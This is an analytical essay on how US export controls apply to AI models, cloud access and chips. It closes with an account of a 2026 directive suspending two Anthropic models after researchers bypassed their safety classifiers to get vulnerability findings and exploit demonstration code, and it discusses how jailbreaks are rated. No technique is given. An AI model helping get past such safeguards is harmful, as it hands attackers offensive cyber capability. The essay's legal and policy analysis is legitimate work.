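Suppose a company trains a small vision model to steer an anti-tank missile. The arms regulations have no compute threshold, so the model's size doesn't matter. The missile is on the Munitions List, its guidance system is specially designed for it, and the weights are software directly related to both. The company therefore needs permission to send the weights to a factory in Germany.

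A model that works badly is still software "for use in or with" the missile, so it meets the definition, and selling a failed prototype to a foreign buyer requires the same permission as selling a good one. This makes some sense because foreign engineers can learn a lot from a failed prototype.

The company also has to classify the rest of the project. Infrared pictures of tanks, labeled to match what the missile's sensor detects, may be technical data if they are required for the design. Standard learning algorithms probably aren't technical data, and SIPRI points out that they have so many uses that they would usually fall outside the controls even when the finished model is controlled.

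Suppose the company had planned from the start to sell the same tracking model for camera drones that follow skiers. If its records from the time show this, the model may not be specially designed for the missile. But those records won't help if the product is a fire control system, because the entry for those systems doesn't contain the words "specially designed".

### A commercial model fine-tuned on technical data

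Next, the Oregon company fine-tunes Heron on 10,000 pages of unclassified repair manuals for a fighter's radar, so that American mechanics can ask it questions. The manuals are technical data, so the company can violate ITAR before it has a finished model. Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) notes that AI companies often employ people abroad to label training data. Sending those workers the manuals would be an export. Pasting the manuals into a public chatbot may also be an export, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Open Source Software and Export Control in the Emerging Generative AI Space*.

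It is less clear whether the fine-tuned weights "contain" the manuals. The State Department has published no guidance on this, and law firms approach it differently. Friling Law focuses on the information in the file and concludes that weights may be controlled if they "reflect controlled system characteristics or operational capabilities". Steptoe assesses the model, its training data and its outputs separately. Under this approach, controlled training data makes controlled outputs more likely but does not automatically make the model itself controlled.

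A good technical argument supports Friling Law's reading. As Steptoe notes, researchers have made language models reproduce parts of their training data. The weights also have plenty of room for the manuals, since 10,000 pages of text take up about 30 megabytes and a large model's weights can take up a terabyte. If a foreign buyer can recover the repair instructions by asking the model for them, sending the model differs little from sending the manuals as a PDF.

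But a model can also train on a manual and retain little of it, perhaps only that mechanics use certain abbreviations. The text of the Munitions List gives some support to the view that training on technical data is not enough to make a model a defense article. Many categories cover any part or system that "is being developed using classified information". So the State Department did expressly control products because of the information used to develop them, but only when that information was classified. A model fine-tuned on classified manuals might therefore be a defense article regardless of how much it retains.

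The company can probably avoid the argument for the radar assistant. It built this version of Heron to help maintain a listed radar, so the software is likely to be directly related to a defense article even if nobody can extract a single page from it.

The disagreement matters more when the purpose is civilian. Suppose the company trains an assistant for airport radar and later discovers that a supplier's data included 200 pages about the fighter's radar. The assistant has no military purpose, so its status depends on what the weights contain. The company could try to extract the pages from the weights, and it should treat the weights as technical data if it succeeds. Failure is only weak evidence that the weights don't contain the pages, because someone with more time or a better method might still extract them. The safest course is to remove the pages and retrain, which is cheap for a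 small fine-tuned model but very expensive for a large one trained from scratch.

Companies that treat their weights as technical data can still store them abroad in some cases. BenGera and Horne (2020) explain in *Export Controls in The Age of Artificial Intelligence* that, since March 2020, sending or storing unclassified technical data has not counted as an export if the data is properly encrypted. This helps with backups but not much with running the model on a foreign server, because the server normally has to decrypt the weights first.

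### A general model that answers weapons questions

Suppose the company trained Heron only on public material, and a user abroad asks it how to design a radar that can tell a tank from a car. Heron's ability to answer doesn't make its weights a defense article, because the company developed it for general use, but the answer itself might still be technical data.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's output can be technical data under ITAR, because the definition depends on what the information is for, not on who or what wrote it. The article describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert who had analyzed jurisdiction cases for the State Department. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around the safeguards. Every model produced information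 that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapons.

The institute understandably kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't check the expert's judgment. It also didn't build anything to test whether the answers were correct. Their correctness may matter legally as well as technically, because a wrong drawing is arguably not "required" to make anything.

The company's best defense is that Heron only repeats public information. That is probably right if Heron reproduces a page from a library book. But Just Security argues that a model can combine scattered facts into a design nobody has published, and that answering one user isn't publication. Steptoe, writing mainly about the EAR, said it was unsettled whether a model that combines public data creates something legally new, and thought that controlling such answers would go well beyond existing Commerce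 guidance.

Just Security has the stronger argument about detailed designs. If a human engineer read forty public articles and used them to design a new missile component, few export lawyers would let her email the drawings to a foreign company. It's hard to see why the same drawings should be exempt because a model made them. The argument is weaker for summaries and textbook explanations, which are what most users ask for.

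According to a Just Security article, the company running a closed model is the most plausible exporter, even if a user tricks the model into answering. But classifying one technical document can take an expert hours, and a chatbot may answer millions of questions a day from people whose citizenship the company doesn't know. Refusing every question about aerospace or electronics would make the model useless to many civilian engineers. When the article was published, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on what developers should do.

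Developers also have to consider their own staff. A model under development may have weaker safeguards than the public version, so a foreign employee could get controlled information from it inside the United States. To reduce this risk, Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defense companies already use, which combine staff screening, access limits and logs.

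### An engineer who tunes a model for a foreign army

An American engineer in Singapore doesn't need a license under section 744.6 to tune an open-weight model for a Chinese infantry brigade, but may still need permission from the State Department.

If the model will help aim the brigade's mortars, she is providing a defense service, because mortars and fire control systems are both on the Munitions List and she is helping a foreign army use them. The rule applies even though anyone can download the original weights and the mortars are Chinese. Friling Law warns that virtual meetings and whiteboard sessions can also count as defense services, so she can't avoid the rule by giving advice and letting the brigade write the code. The State Department would refuse permission for China. To help the Polish army, she would need a technical assistance agreement before starting work, which the department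 could approve.

If the model instead schedules food deliveries, tuning it is probably not a defense service, because food and delivery trucks aren't defense articles. Teaching the brigade's officers to plan an attack using a model with the same weights would be different, because the Munitions List includes military training even when it is "not directly related" to any defense article.

A course that teaches supply clerks to use the scheduling tool falls somewhere between these examples. An American who wants to teach such a course in a friendly country could ask the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls for an advisory opinion. *Advisory Opinions From DDTC* (Leeds, 2026) describes the procedure.

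### Exemptions for Australia and the United Kingdom

The State Department has removed much of the licensing for Australia and the United Kingdom. Since September 2024, an exemption linked to AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States, has let approved companies in the three countries exchange many defense articles and services without a license. DLA Piper (2026) reported in January that more than 700 Australian and British persons had become authorized users by the time the State Department issued a final rule.

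An American company could therefore send a targeting model to an authorized user in Bristol without applying for a license, as long as the model isn't on the State Department's list of excluded technologies. The exemption doesn't cover transfers to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

American control also continues after the transfer. Authorized users agree that defense articles made from technical data sent under the exemption remain subject to ITAR's rules on passing them on. If the British company uses American technical data to train its own targeting model, it will probably need the State Department's permission to sell that model to India, even if British engineers did all the training on British computers.

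## Published weights, remote access and the meaning of "export"

People most often get an AI model by downloading published weights or paying for access over the internet. The Commerce Department's rules place few limits on either. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, and for years BIS took the view that a customer who only uses a hosted model receives no export.

### Why published weights fall outside the EAR

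Section 734.7 of the EAR treats unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A library book qualifies, and so does a file on a public website. Even the rule on military-intelligence users doesn't cover published items, because they aren't subject to the EAR. If the Oregon company posts Heron's weights online and a GRU officer downloads them, the company has not violated the EAR.

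The exclusion for published weights has a practical basis, since requiring a license for something anyone can download would stop very few people. It also has a constitutional basis, because requiring government permission to publish is close to censorship. In 1978, the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms regulations' limits on publishing cryptography were unconstitutional.

Whether a model is published is not always obvious. If the company gives Heron's weights to 200 universities that promise not to share them, the weights are still subject to the EAR because of that promise. A license that lets everyone copy the weights but forbids certain uses probably does not prevent publication, since the test is about dissemination, not use. If someone fine-tunes published weights in Oregon and keeps the new weights private, they are subject to the EAR.

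Leaked weights are a harder case. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted them for anyone to download. Nothing in Section 734.7 covers whether the owner has to agree to publication, so under its wording leaked weights may also count as published.

BIS has made exceptions to the exclusion for published material. Some encryption software stays under the EAR after publication unless its source code meets certain conditions. Files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun also stay under the EAR. These exceptions are possible precedents for weights, which a computer can also use directly and which people don't read for information.

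The Bureau of Industry and Security left published weights outside 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule, although it could have tried to add a similar exception for weights. Repealing that entry therefore changed nothing for published weights.

Just Security argues against export controls on open models because developers would have to identify everyone who downloads them, which would destroy open access. It expects such controls to hold back American innovation while doing little about foreign risks or misuse at home. The point about access is hard to dispute, since a model that only approved customers can download is not open. The point about foreign risks depends on which country has the best open model. If it is American, a control might delay a foreign army by some months, but the control achieves nothing if a Chinese company has published an equally good model.

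### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, courts considered whether the government may require a license to publish software. Encryption programs were on the Munitions List until the end of 1996, when the Commerce Department took over export controls for most of them.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The judges found that source code is a form of expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that requires speakers to get official permission before speaking. American courts rarely accept prior restraints, and only with strict procedural safeguards.

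The panel called its ruling narrow and did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people can't easily read. *Bernstein* remains influential, but it is not binding precedent because the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. BIS relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code without a license, but that he needed one for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate it under intermediate scrutiny because code also performs functions. Under that standard, a regulation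 must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed, and did not decide whether they met the standard.

### Are weights speech?

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that the encryption cases don't help developers much, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still treats limits on open release or on access to a hosted model as a possible prior restraint.

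An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Government restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in First Amendment law. The article accepts that this is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these. A chatbot may name a favorite Beatle even if nobody at the company that made it shares that opinion, so its output is hard to treat as communication from one person to another. The article does not conclude that weights and outputs have no First Amendment protection.

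Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself. A terabyte of numbers is much closer to object code than to Bernstein's program, which a cryptographer could read and learn from. Training a model on human writing doesn't make its weights a message from the developer.

The government's reason for a control might matter more than the nature of the file, though. If officials restrict Heron because it can break into computer networks without human help, they are concerned about what the software does. If they restrict it because it explains radar design too well, they are objecting to information, and a court would probably be much more skeptical. A general-purpose model has military uses of both kinds, so the same license requirement could be much easier to defend for one capability than for another.

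### What a license to publish would need

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections because it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible, since the protections would place some burden on the government, but without them a court could strike down the whole system.

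The Supreme Court set out the main protections for speech that requires a license in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor has to decide within a short, fixed time. To block a film, the censor has to go to court and prove its case, and the court has to rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a license because they dislike the speaker.

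The usual export license would do badly on this test. BIS decides applications under very broad standards, national security and foreign policy. The 90-day limit has exceptions, and the *Bernstein* panel objected that an appeal to the President had no time limit. The applicant, not the government, has to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agency action, although a court can still hear a constitutional claim. An is-informed letter would do even worse, because the company might learn the standard only when the letter arrives.

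A license designed around *Freedman* might apply only to models that pass a published test for a particular capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in protected networks. The government would have 30 days to examine the model, after which the developer could publish it unless a judge had blocked publication. This system would require capability assessment, because "clear standards" are difficult to write without specifying what a model must be able to do to need a license. A film censor who misses the deadline can still prosecute the cinema, but if the government missed this one, there is a real risk that the developer would publish dangerous weights that nobody could recall.

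### Where controls can still act on open models

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Existing American law has a few possible chokepoints.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, they are still subject to the EAR, and BIS could restrict private copies. But BIS has no clear power to forbid publication, because posting the weights takes them outside the rules. To forbid it, BIS would probably have to write an exception like the one for gun files, and then defend it against the arguments from *Bernstein*. American rules would also not stop a company in Hangzhou from training a model on its own chips and publishing it.

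A large open-weight model is of little use to an army without enough chips to run it, and chips are physical goods that someone has to ship. The army may also need expert help. Section 744.6 restricts the help Americans can give to military intelligence, even when the weights are public, and the arms regulations restrict help with weapons.

These controls work best against large and demanding uses. A cyber unit needs many chips to run thousands of copies of a model at once to search for software flaws, but a supply office could summarize its reports with a single server, and its own staff could probably install the model.

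### The cloud opinions of 2009 to 2014

Before BIS applied its rules to AI models, it had to decide how they applied to cloud computing. It published three advisory opinions explaining how it interprets its regulations.

In January 2009, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the EAR. The customer uses a machine that stays where it is. In 2011, BIS considered a cloud company whose foreign employees might see customers' controlled data while maintaining the system. It found that the company was not the exporter of that data and did not need deemed-export licenses for those employees. BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014 and applied similar reasoning to hosted software.

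According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company that keeps a program on an American server and lets people abroad use it is not exporting the program, as long as they can't download it and don't receive code, a license key or controlled technology. By this reasoning, Heron's weights are not exported when an engineer in Shanghai asks Heron to rewrite a shipping contract, because the engineer receives only the contract and the weights stay in Oregon.

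The opinions leave a gap in the military rules. Sections 744.21 and 744.22 require a license to export, reexport or transfer an item. If using Heron online is none of these, the Oregon company would not need a license under either section to sell a subscription to a Chinese army unit. But section 744.6 also covers services by Americans, so the company would probably need a license if it knowingly served the army's Intelligence Bureau, even though it exported nothing.

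BIS wrote these opinions for software such as design tools and databases. A language model is different because people can use its answers to train another model. A customer who collects enough of Heron's answers can copy some of its skills without seeing the weights, so the claim that nothing has left the country is less convincing.

### The opposite position of June 2026

In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated access through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model, as a "release" that can require a license. Mayer Brown noted that the three cloud opinions were still on BIS's website at the time. Companies therefore had conflicting official guidance on whether remote access can require a license.

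The letter is difficult to fit into the regulations. Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code. A hosted model's answer doesn't normally reveal its weights or its code. The letter fits the regulations only if the model itself is technology and using it counts as revealing it.

Technology must also be necessary for developing, producing or using some item, and Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter does not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so the drafters almost certainly weren't thinking of chatbots.

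The department would have had a stronger case if it had relied on particular answers from the model. Working attack code can be controlled software or technology no matter who or what writes it, so sending it to a foreign customer could be an export even if giving access to the model is not. Mayer Brown considers a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS is concerned with what these models can produce for an attacker and claims no authority over AI models generally. That reading would not cover a model that can't help an attacker, such as a simple translation tool.

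The department's position is easier to defend as policy, because a spy agency looking for flaws in a navy's software can do a lot of damage with just a subscription. But remote access and owning the weights carry different risks. The developer of a hosted model can see requests, refuse some of them and close the account, whereas a buyer with its own copy can remove the safeguards and work in private. China's proposed controls make this distinction, since they would let foreign customers use restricted models over the internet.

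### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle the question of authority by amending the 2018 Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among forthcoming legislation on December 4. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

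Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't already have this power, since Congress otherwise would not need to grant it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. The bill would also control nothing until BIS wrote a rule deciding which items, users and kinds of access need a license. A rule for rented chips might look very different from one for chatbots.

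### How the November 2026 rule reaches rented computing

The rule of November 19, 2026, adds section 744.24, which requires a license for chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. Shipping a chip to Malaysia, for example, has always been an export, so BIS could impose this requirement without changing the definition of "export" or deciding whether it covers remote access.

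The same approach applies to chips that are already abroad, because a change of use counts as a transfer. The Malaysian data center that bought chips for local banks would need a license before providing significant computing power to a Chinese AI company. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the owner had no part in the original sale. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, so a company can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

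Wiley describes the rule as narrowing the old cloud opinions without, on its face, overturning them entirely. The rule's wording is also in tension with the June letter. If BIS were confident that remote access is an export, it could have regulated the rental directly.

Installing chips in a U.S. data center is not an export, so a Chinese company that rents them there is probably outside section 744.24, which BIS presents as a control on "overseas data centers". The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS a way to close this gap.

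### What counts as significant

Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the limit.

At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the old threshold in 4E091. The rule therefore lets a Chinese company rent a cluster of this size, which is much too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

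But 750 chips are enough for many military purposes. The tank-recognition model described earlier takes 6 × 10^20 operations to train, so this cluster could train it in about 33 minutes. An army could also use the cluster to fine-tune an open-weight model on its own documents. If the model has 50 billion active parameters and the documents contain a billion tokens, fine-tuning takes 3 × 10^20 operations, or about 17 minutes. In practice both jobs would take longer, but the limit would not prevent either.

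A customer can't get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance work over a network as one system. Unconnected sites seem to count separately. This loophole is of limited use for training, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, but it would be more useful to a customer who only wants to run many copies of a finished model.

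### Headquarters as the trigger

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule mainly by citing the dangers of weapons development and cyber-espionage. It also named cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

However, the trigger is the headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent, not military use. A Shanghai company that makes children's games is covered if it rents enough chips, and so is its subsidiary in Frankfurt. An arms company based outside the D:5 countries and Macau is not covered by this section, whatever it builds. (The location of the data center doesn't matter either. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the rule as covering data centers in embargoed countries, which is a mistake.)

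BIS expects providers to check a customer's direct and indirect ownership too. But a company that moves its headquarters out of China, as Manus did when it went to Singapore in 2025, might no longer trigger section 744.24 if it has no Chinese parent. A front company with a hidden owner could also pass the check.

The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, which in BIS's view do not pose the same threat, depends on how the customer uses the chips. Because the same chips can also train a language model, a provider relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. The headquarters test otherwise makes such knowledge unnecessary.

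Data centers that already serve these companies above the limit and miss the 90-day deadline of February 17, 2027, "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily remove chips from a building in Malaysia, but it has leverage over the operator, who will want new ones. BIS called the control a logical extension of its existing ones. Morrison Foerster considered some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, and Wiley wrote that the earlier rules did not bar data centers from offering this access.

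The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Together, the two requirements address both smuggling and remote use of the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened in the fellow's experience. BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Both the limit and the method of adding up linked sites could still change.

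### A download, a subscription and a theft

A Chinese army unit that wants a capable language model could download an open-weight model, subscribe to a hosted one such as Heron, or steal Heron's weights.

| Route | Does the EAR control the model or access to it? | What else American law can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Download of published weights | No, because the weights are published | Chips to run the model; American help for military intelligence or with weapons |
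| Subscription to a hosted model | Not under the cloud opinions; yes if BIS sends a letter like the one in June 2026 and it survives in court | Services for military intelligence under section 744.6; controlled information in the answers |
| Stolen closed weights | Yes, but whether the export needs a license depends on the recipient | Criminal law on hacking and trade secrets; chips to run the model |

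Whether the unit is an infantry brigade or the army's Intelligence Bureau makes no difference to the download. It does matter for the subscription, because section 744.6 covers the Bureau but not the brigade. Even then, the Oregon company has to know who its customer is, and an officer can open an account under a false name. Section 744.24 is unlikely to help, because a few hundred people asking questions use far fewer than 750 chips.

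The export rules on theft of weights are surprisingly weak. An employee who copies Heron's weights and takes them to Shanghai has exported an EAR99 item. If the weights go to the Intelligence Bureau and the employee knew they would, the export violates the military-intelligence rule. If they go to the army's logistics office or to a private company, the export may not need a license, and prosecutors would have to rely on the laws against stealing trade secrets. Under 4E091, the employee would have needed a license to take the weights anywhere abroad if Heron had been above the threshold.

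Where the theft did violate the EAR, the regulations also forbid anyone from knowingly storing, moving or servicing the stolen weights. A cloud company in Singapore that knew about the theft, for example, could not lawfully host them. This rule would hinder a thief who needs to rent computers, but not an army that has its own.

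## The June 2026 export directive on two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department is publicly known to have applied a military end-use rule to a deployed AI model only once. In June 2026 it used an is-informed letter to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, and it lifted the restriction 18 days later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced models).

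### From release to shutdown

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026, with only a limited group, because it thought the model was too good at finding software flaws to release widely. By early June, about 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. If a user asked about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model called Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

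The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Then researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. A source familiar with the company said that Anthropic got 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

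Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. From then on, Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig warned business customers to look for indirect uses too, since a sales tool or coding program might send requests to Fable 5 in the background.

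### What the government had seen

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These results are the only specific evidence of capability that the government is known to have had when it sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials described the evidence only verbally and that the letter gave no details.

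Officials thought the bypass was much more serious than Anthropic did. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found the bypass, which opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Neither claim came with published test results.

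Anthropic then ran comparison tests, in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. It named eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a letter to Anthropic could not have kept this particular capability from Chinese military intelligence.

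Anthropic chose the tests and had an interest in the result, but outsiders mostly agreed with it on this point. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* said the capabilities in the Amazon report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

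The government has a better argument about the abilities the safeguards were blocking. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so a complete bypass of its safeguards would have given any subscriber those abilities. The comparison tests don't address this risk, because they cover only what the Amazon researchers got the model to do, and someone else might have got further.

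How likely that was depends on how the safeguards fail. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. It sets them to block many harmless requests too, so a request that slips past is usually still harmless. A jailbreak, or technique for bypassing safeguards, can be minor, letting through mostly harmless requests like these. It can also be narrow but harmful, or "universal", unlocking a whole class of dangerous behavior. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one, although testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release.

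The Amazon report was therefore decent evidence that the safeguards could fail, but weak evidence that a failure would help an attacker much. Officials may have inferred that a minor jailbreak within three days of release made a major one more likely. It probably did, but it's hard to say by how much.

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on four things:

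- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone can find out about it.

The Amazon technique scores low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, but high on the first two if the officials who spoke of "full" cyber abilities were right. The two sides disagreed about something a third party could have tested.

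### Software flaws and conventional weapons

According to Dawn, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Finding software flaws is a military capability because an intelligence service can use them to break into an enemy's networks. Such a service also translates documents, sorts intercepted messages and studies satellite photographs, but the published evidence on Fable 5 doesn't cover any of that work.

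The evidence covers conventional weapons even less. Nobody reported testing whether Fable 5 helps an engineer design a missile, jam a radar or aim artillery. Skill at finding flaws in code suggests that a model would also be useful for programming some military systems, but it is weak evidence that the model could guide a drone. Neither Anthropic's comparison tests nor the Amazon technique, even if it had turned out to be devastating, would show whether Fable 5 was dangerous in these ways.

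### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

The administration said that it asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as writing that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic did not take the request seriously enough. Other sources said the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of the President's new executive order on AI.

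A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the first call contained only a request to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details. The source said the company never refused to fix anything.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the calls that the bypass was narrow and resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. So Anthropic probably declined to withdraw the model, but there is much less evidence that it refused to repair it. The repair came during about two weeks of work with the government, and nobody could have done it in 90 minutes without a written description of the problem.

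Some people suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. But the warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in the company, and two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model too. Hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials less patient, but they also seem to have been worried about the model.

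Export specialists disagreed about whether the government should have acted so fast. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, found the government's case persuasive. On this view, officials who fear that foreigners could unlock dangerous capabilities should stop the exports first and argue about the technical merits later. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the same bureau had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China.

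Loveless's argument is strongest when a pause does little damage and the harm it might prevent would be irreversible. Here the pause took a product away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people, while weaker models with the demonstrated capability stayed on sale. A shorter order limited to Fable's cyber functions might have provided the same time if Anthropic could have blocked those functions reliably, which the two sides disputed.

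### Is a model "technology"?

One of the two legal grounds in the letter was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. For it to apply here, a model had to count as technology and a user's access had to count as an export.

Rozenshtein considered what the government might be controlling. The weights fit the law best, but they stayed on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees. Some of those employees might have been best placed to fix the safeguards. Particular answers, such as attack code, could also count as technology under the law. Rozenshtein wrote that it was "far from clear" that remote use of a model is itself an export.

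*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay published after the lawsuit described below, takes the argument further. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay also addresses the idea of controlling dangerous answers, arguing that the letter names the two models, not any type of answer, and that answers the model has not yet written are only potential.

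Commerce could object that users can extract a model's skills through distillation, which means collecting a great many of its answers and training another model on them. The essay argues that this shouldn't make access to the model a release, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

The analogy works for foreigners inside the United States, where the exclusion for object code applies. It helps less for users abroad, because sending them a copy of the object code would be an ordinary export. But Commerce would have to show that Anthropic had sent them something controlled, and under the old cloud opinions, hosting a program for users doesn't count as sending it to them.

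The essay suggests, less convincingly, that Anthropic might rely on the exclusion for published software because so many people had access to Fable 5. The exclusion covers things that the public can obtain, and these people could use the model but not download it. The essay also assumes that 4E091 was no longer available, though the entry was formally still in the regulations. That entry covered only weights, so it would not have solved the problem of access.

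### A worldwide requirement from a rule about ten countries

The letter's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the part of the military-intelligence rule that allows is-informed letters. That rule covers ten countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person. Anthropic would have needed a license to let a French user do even routine civilian work with Fable 5.

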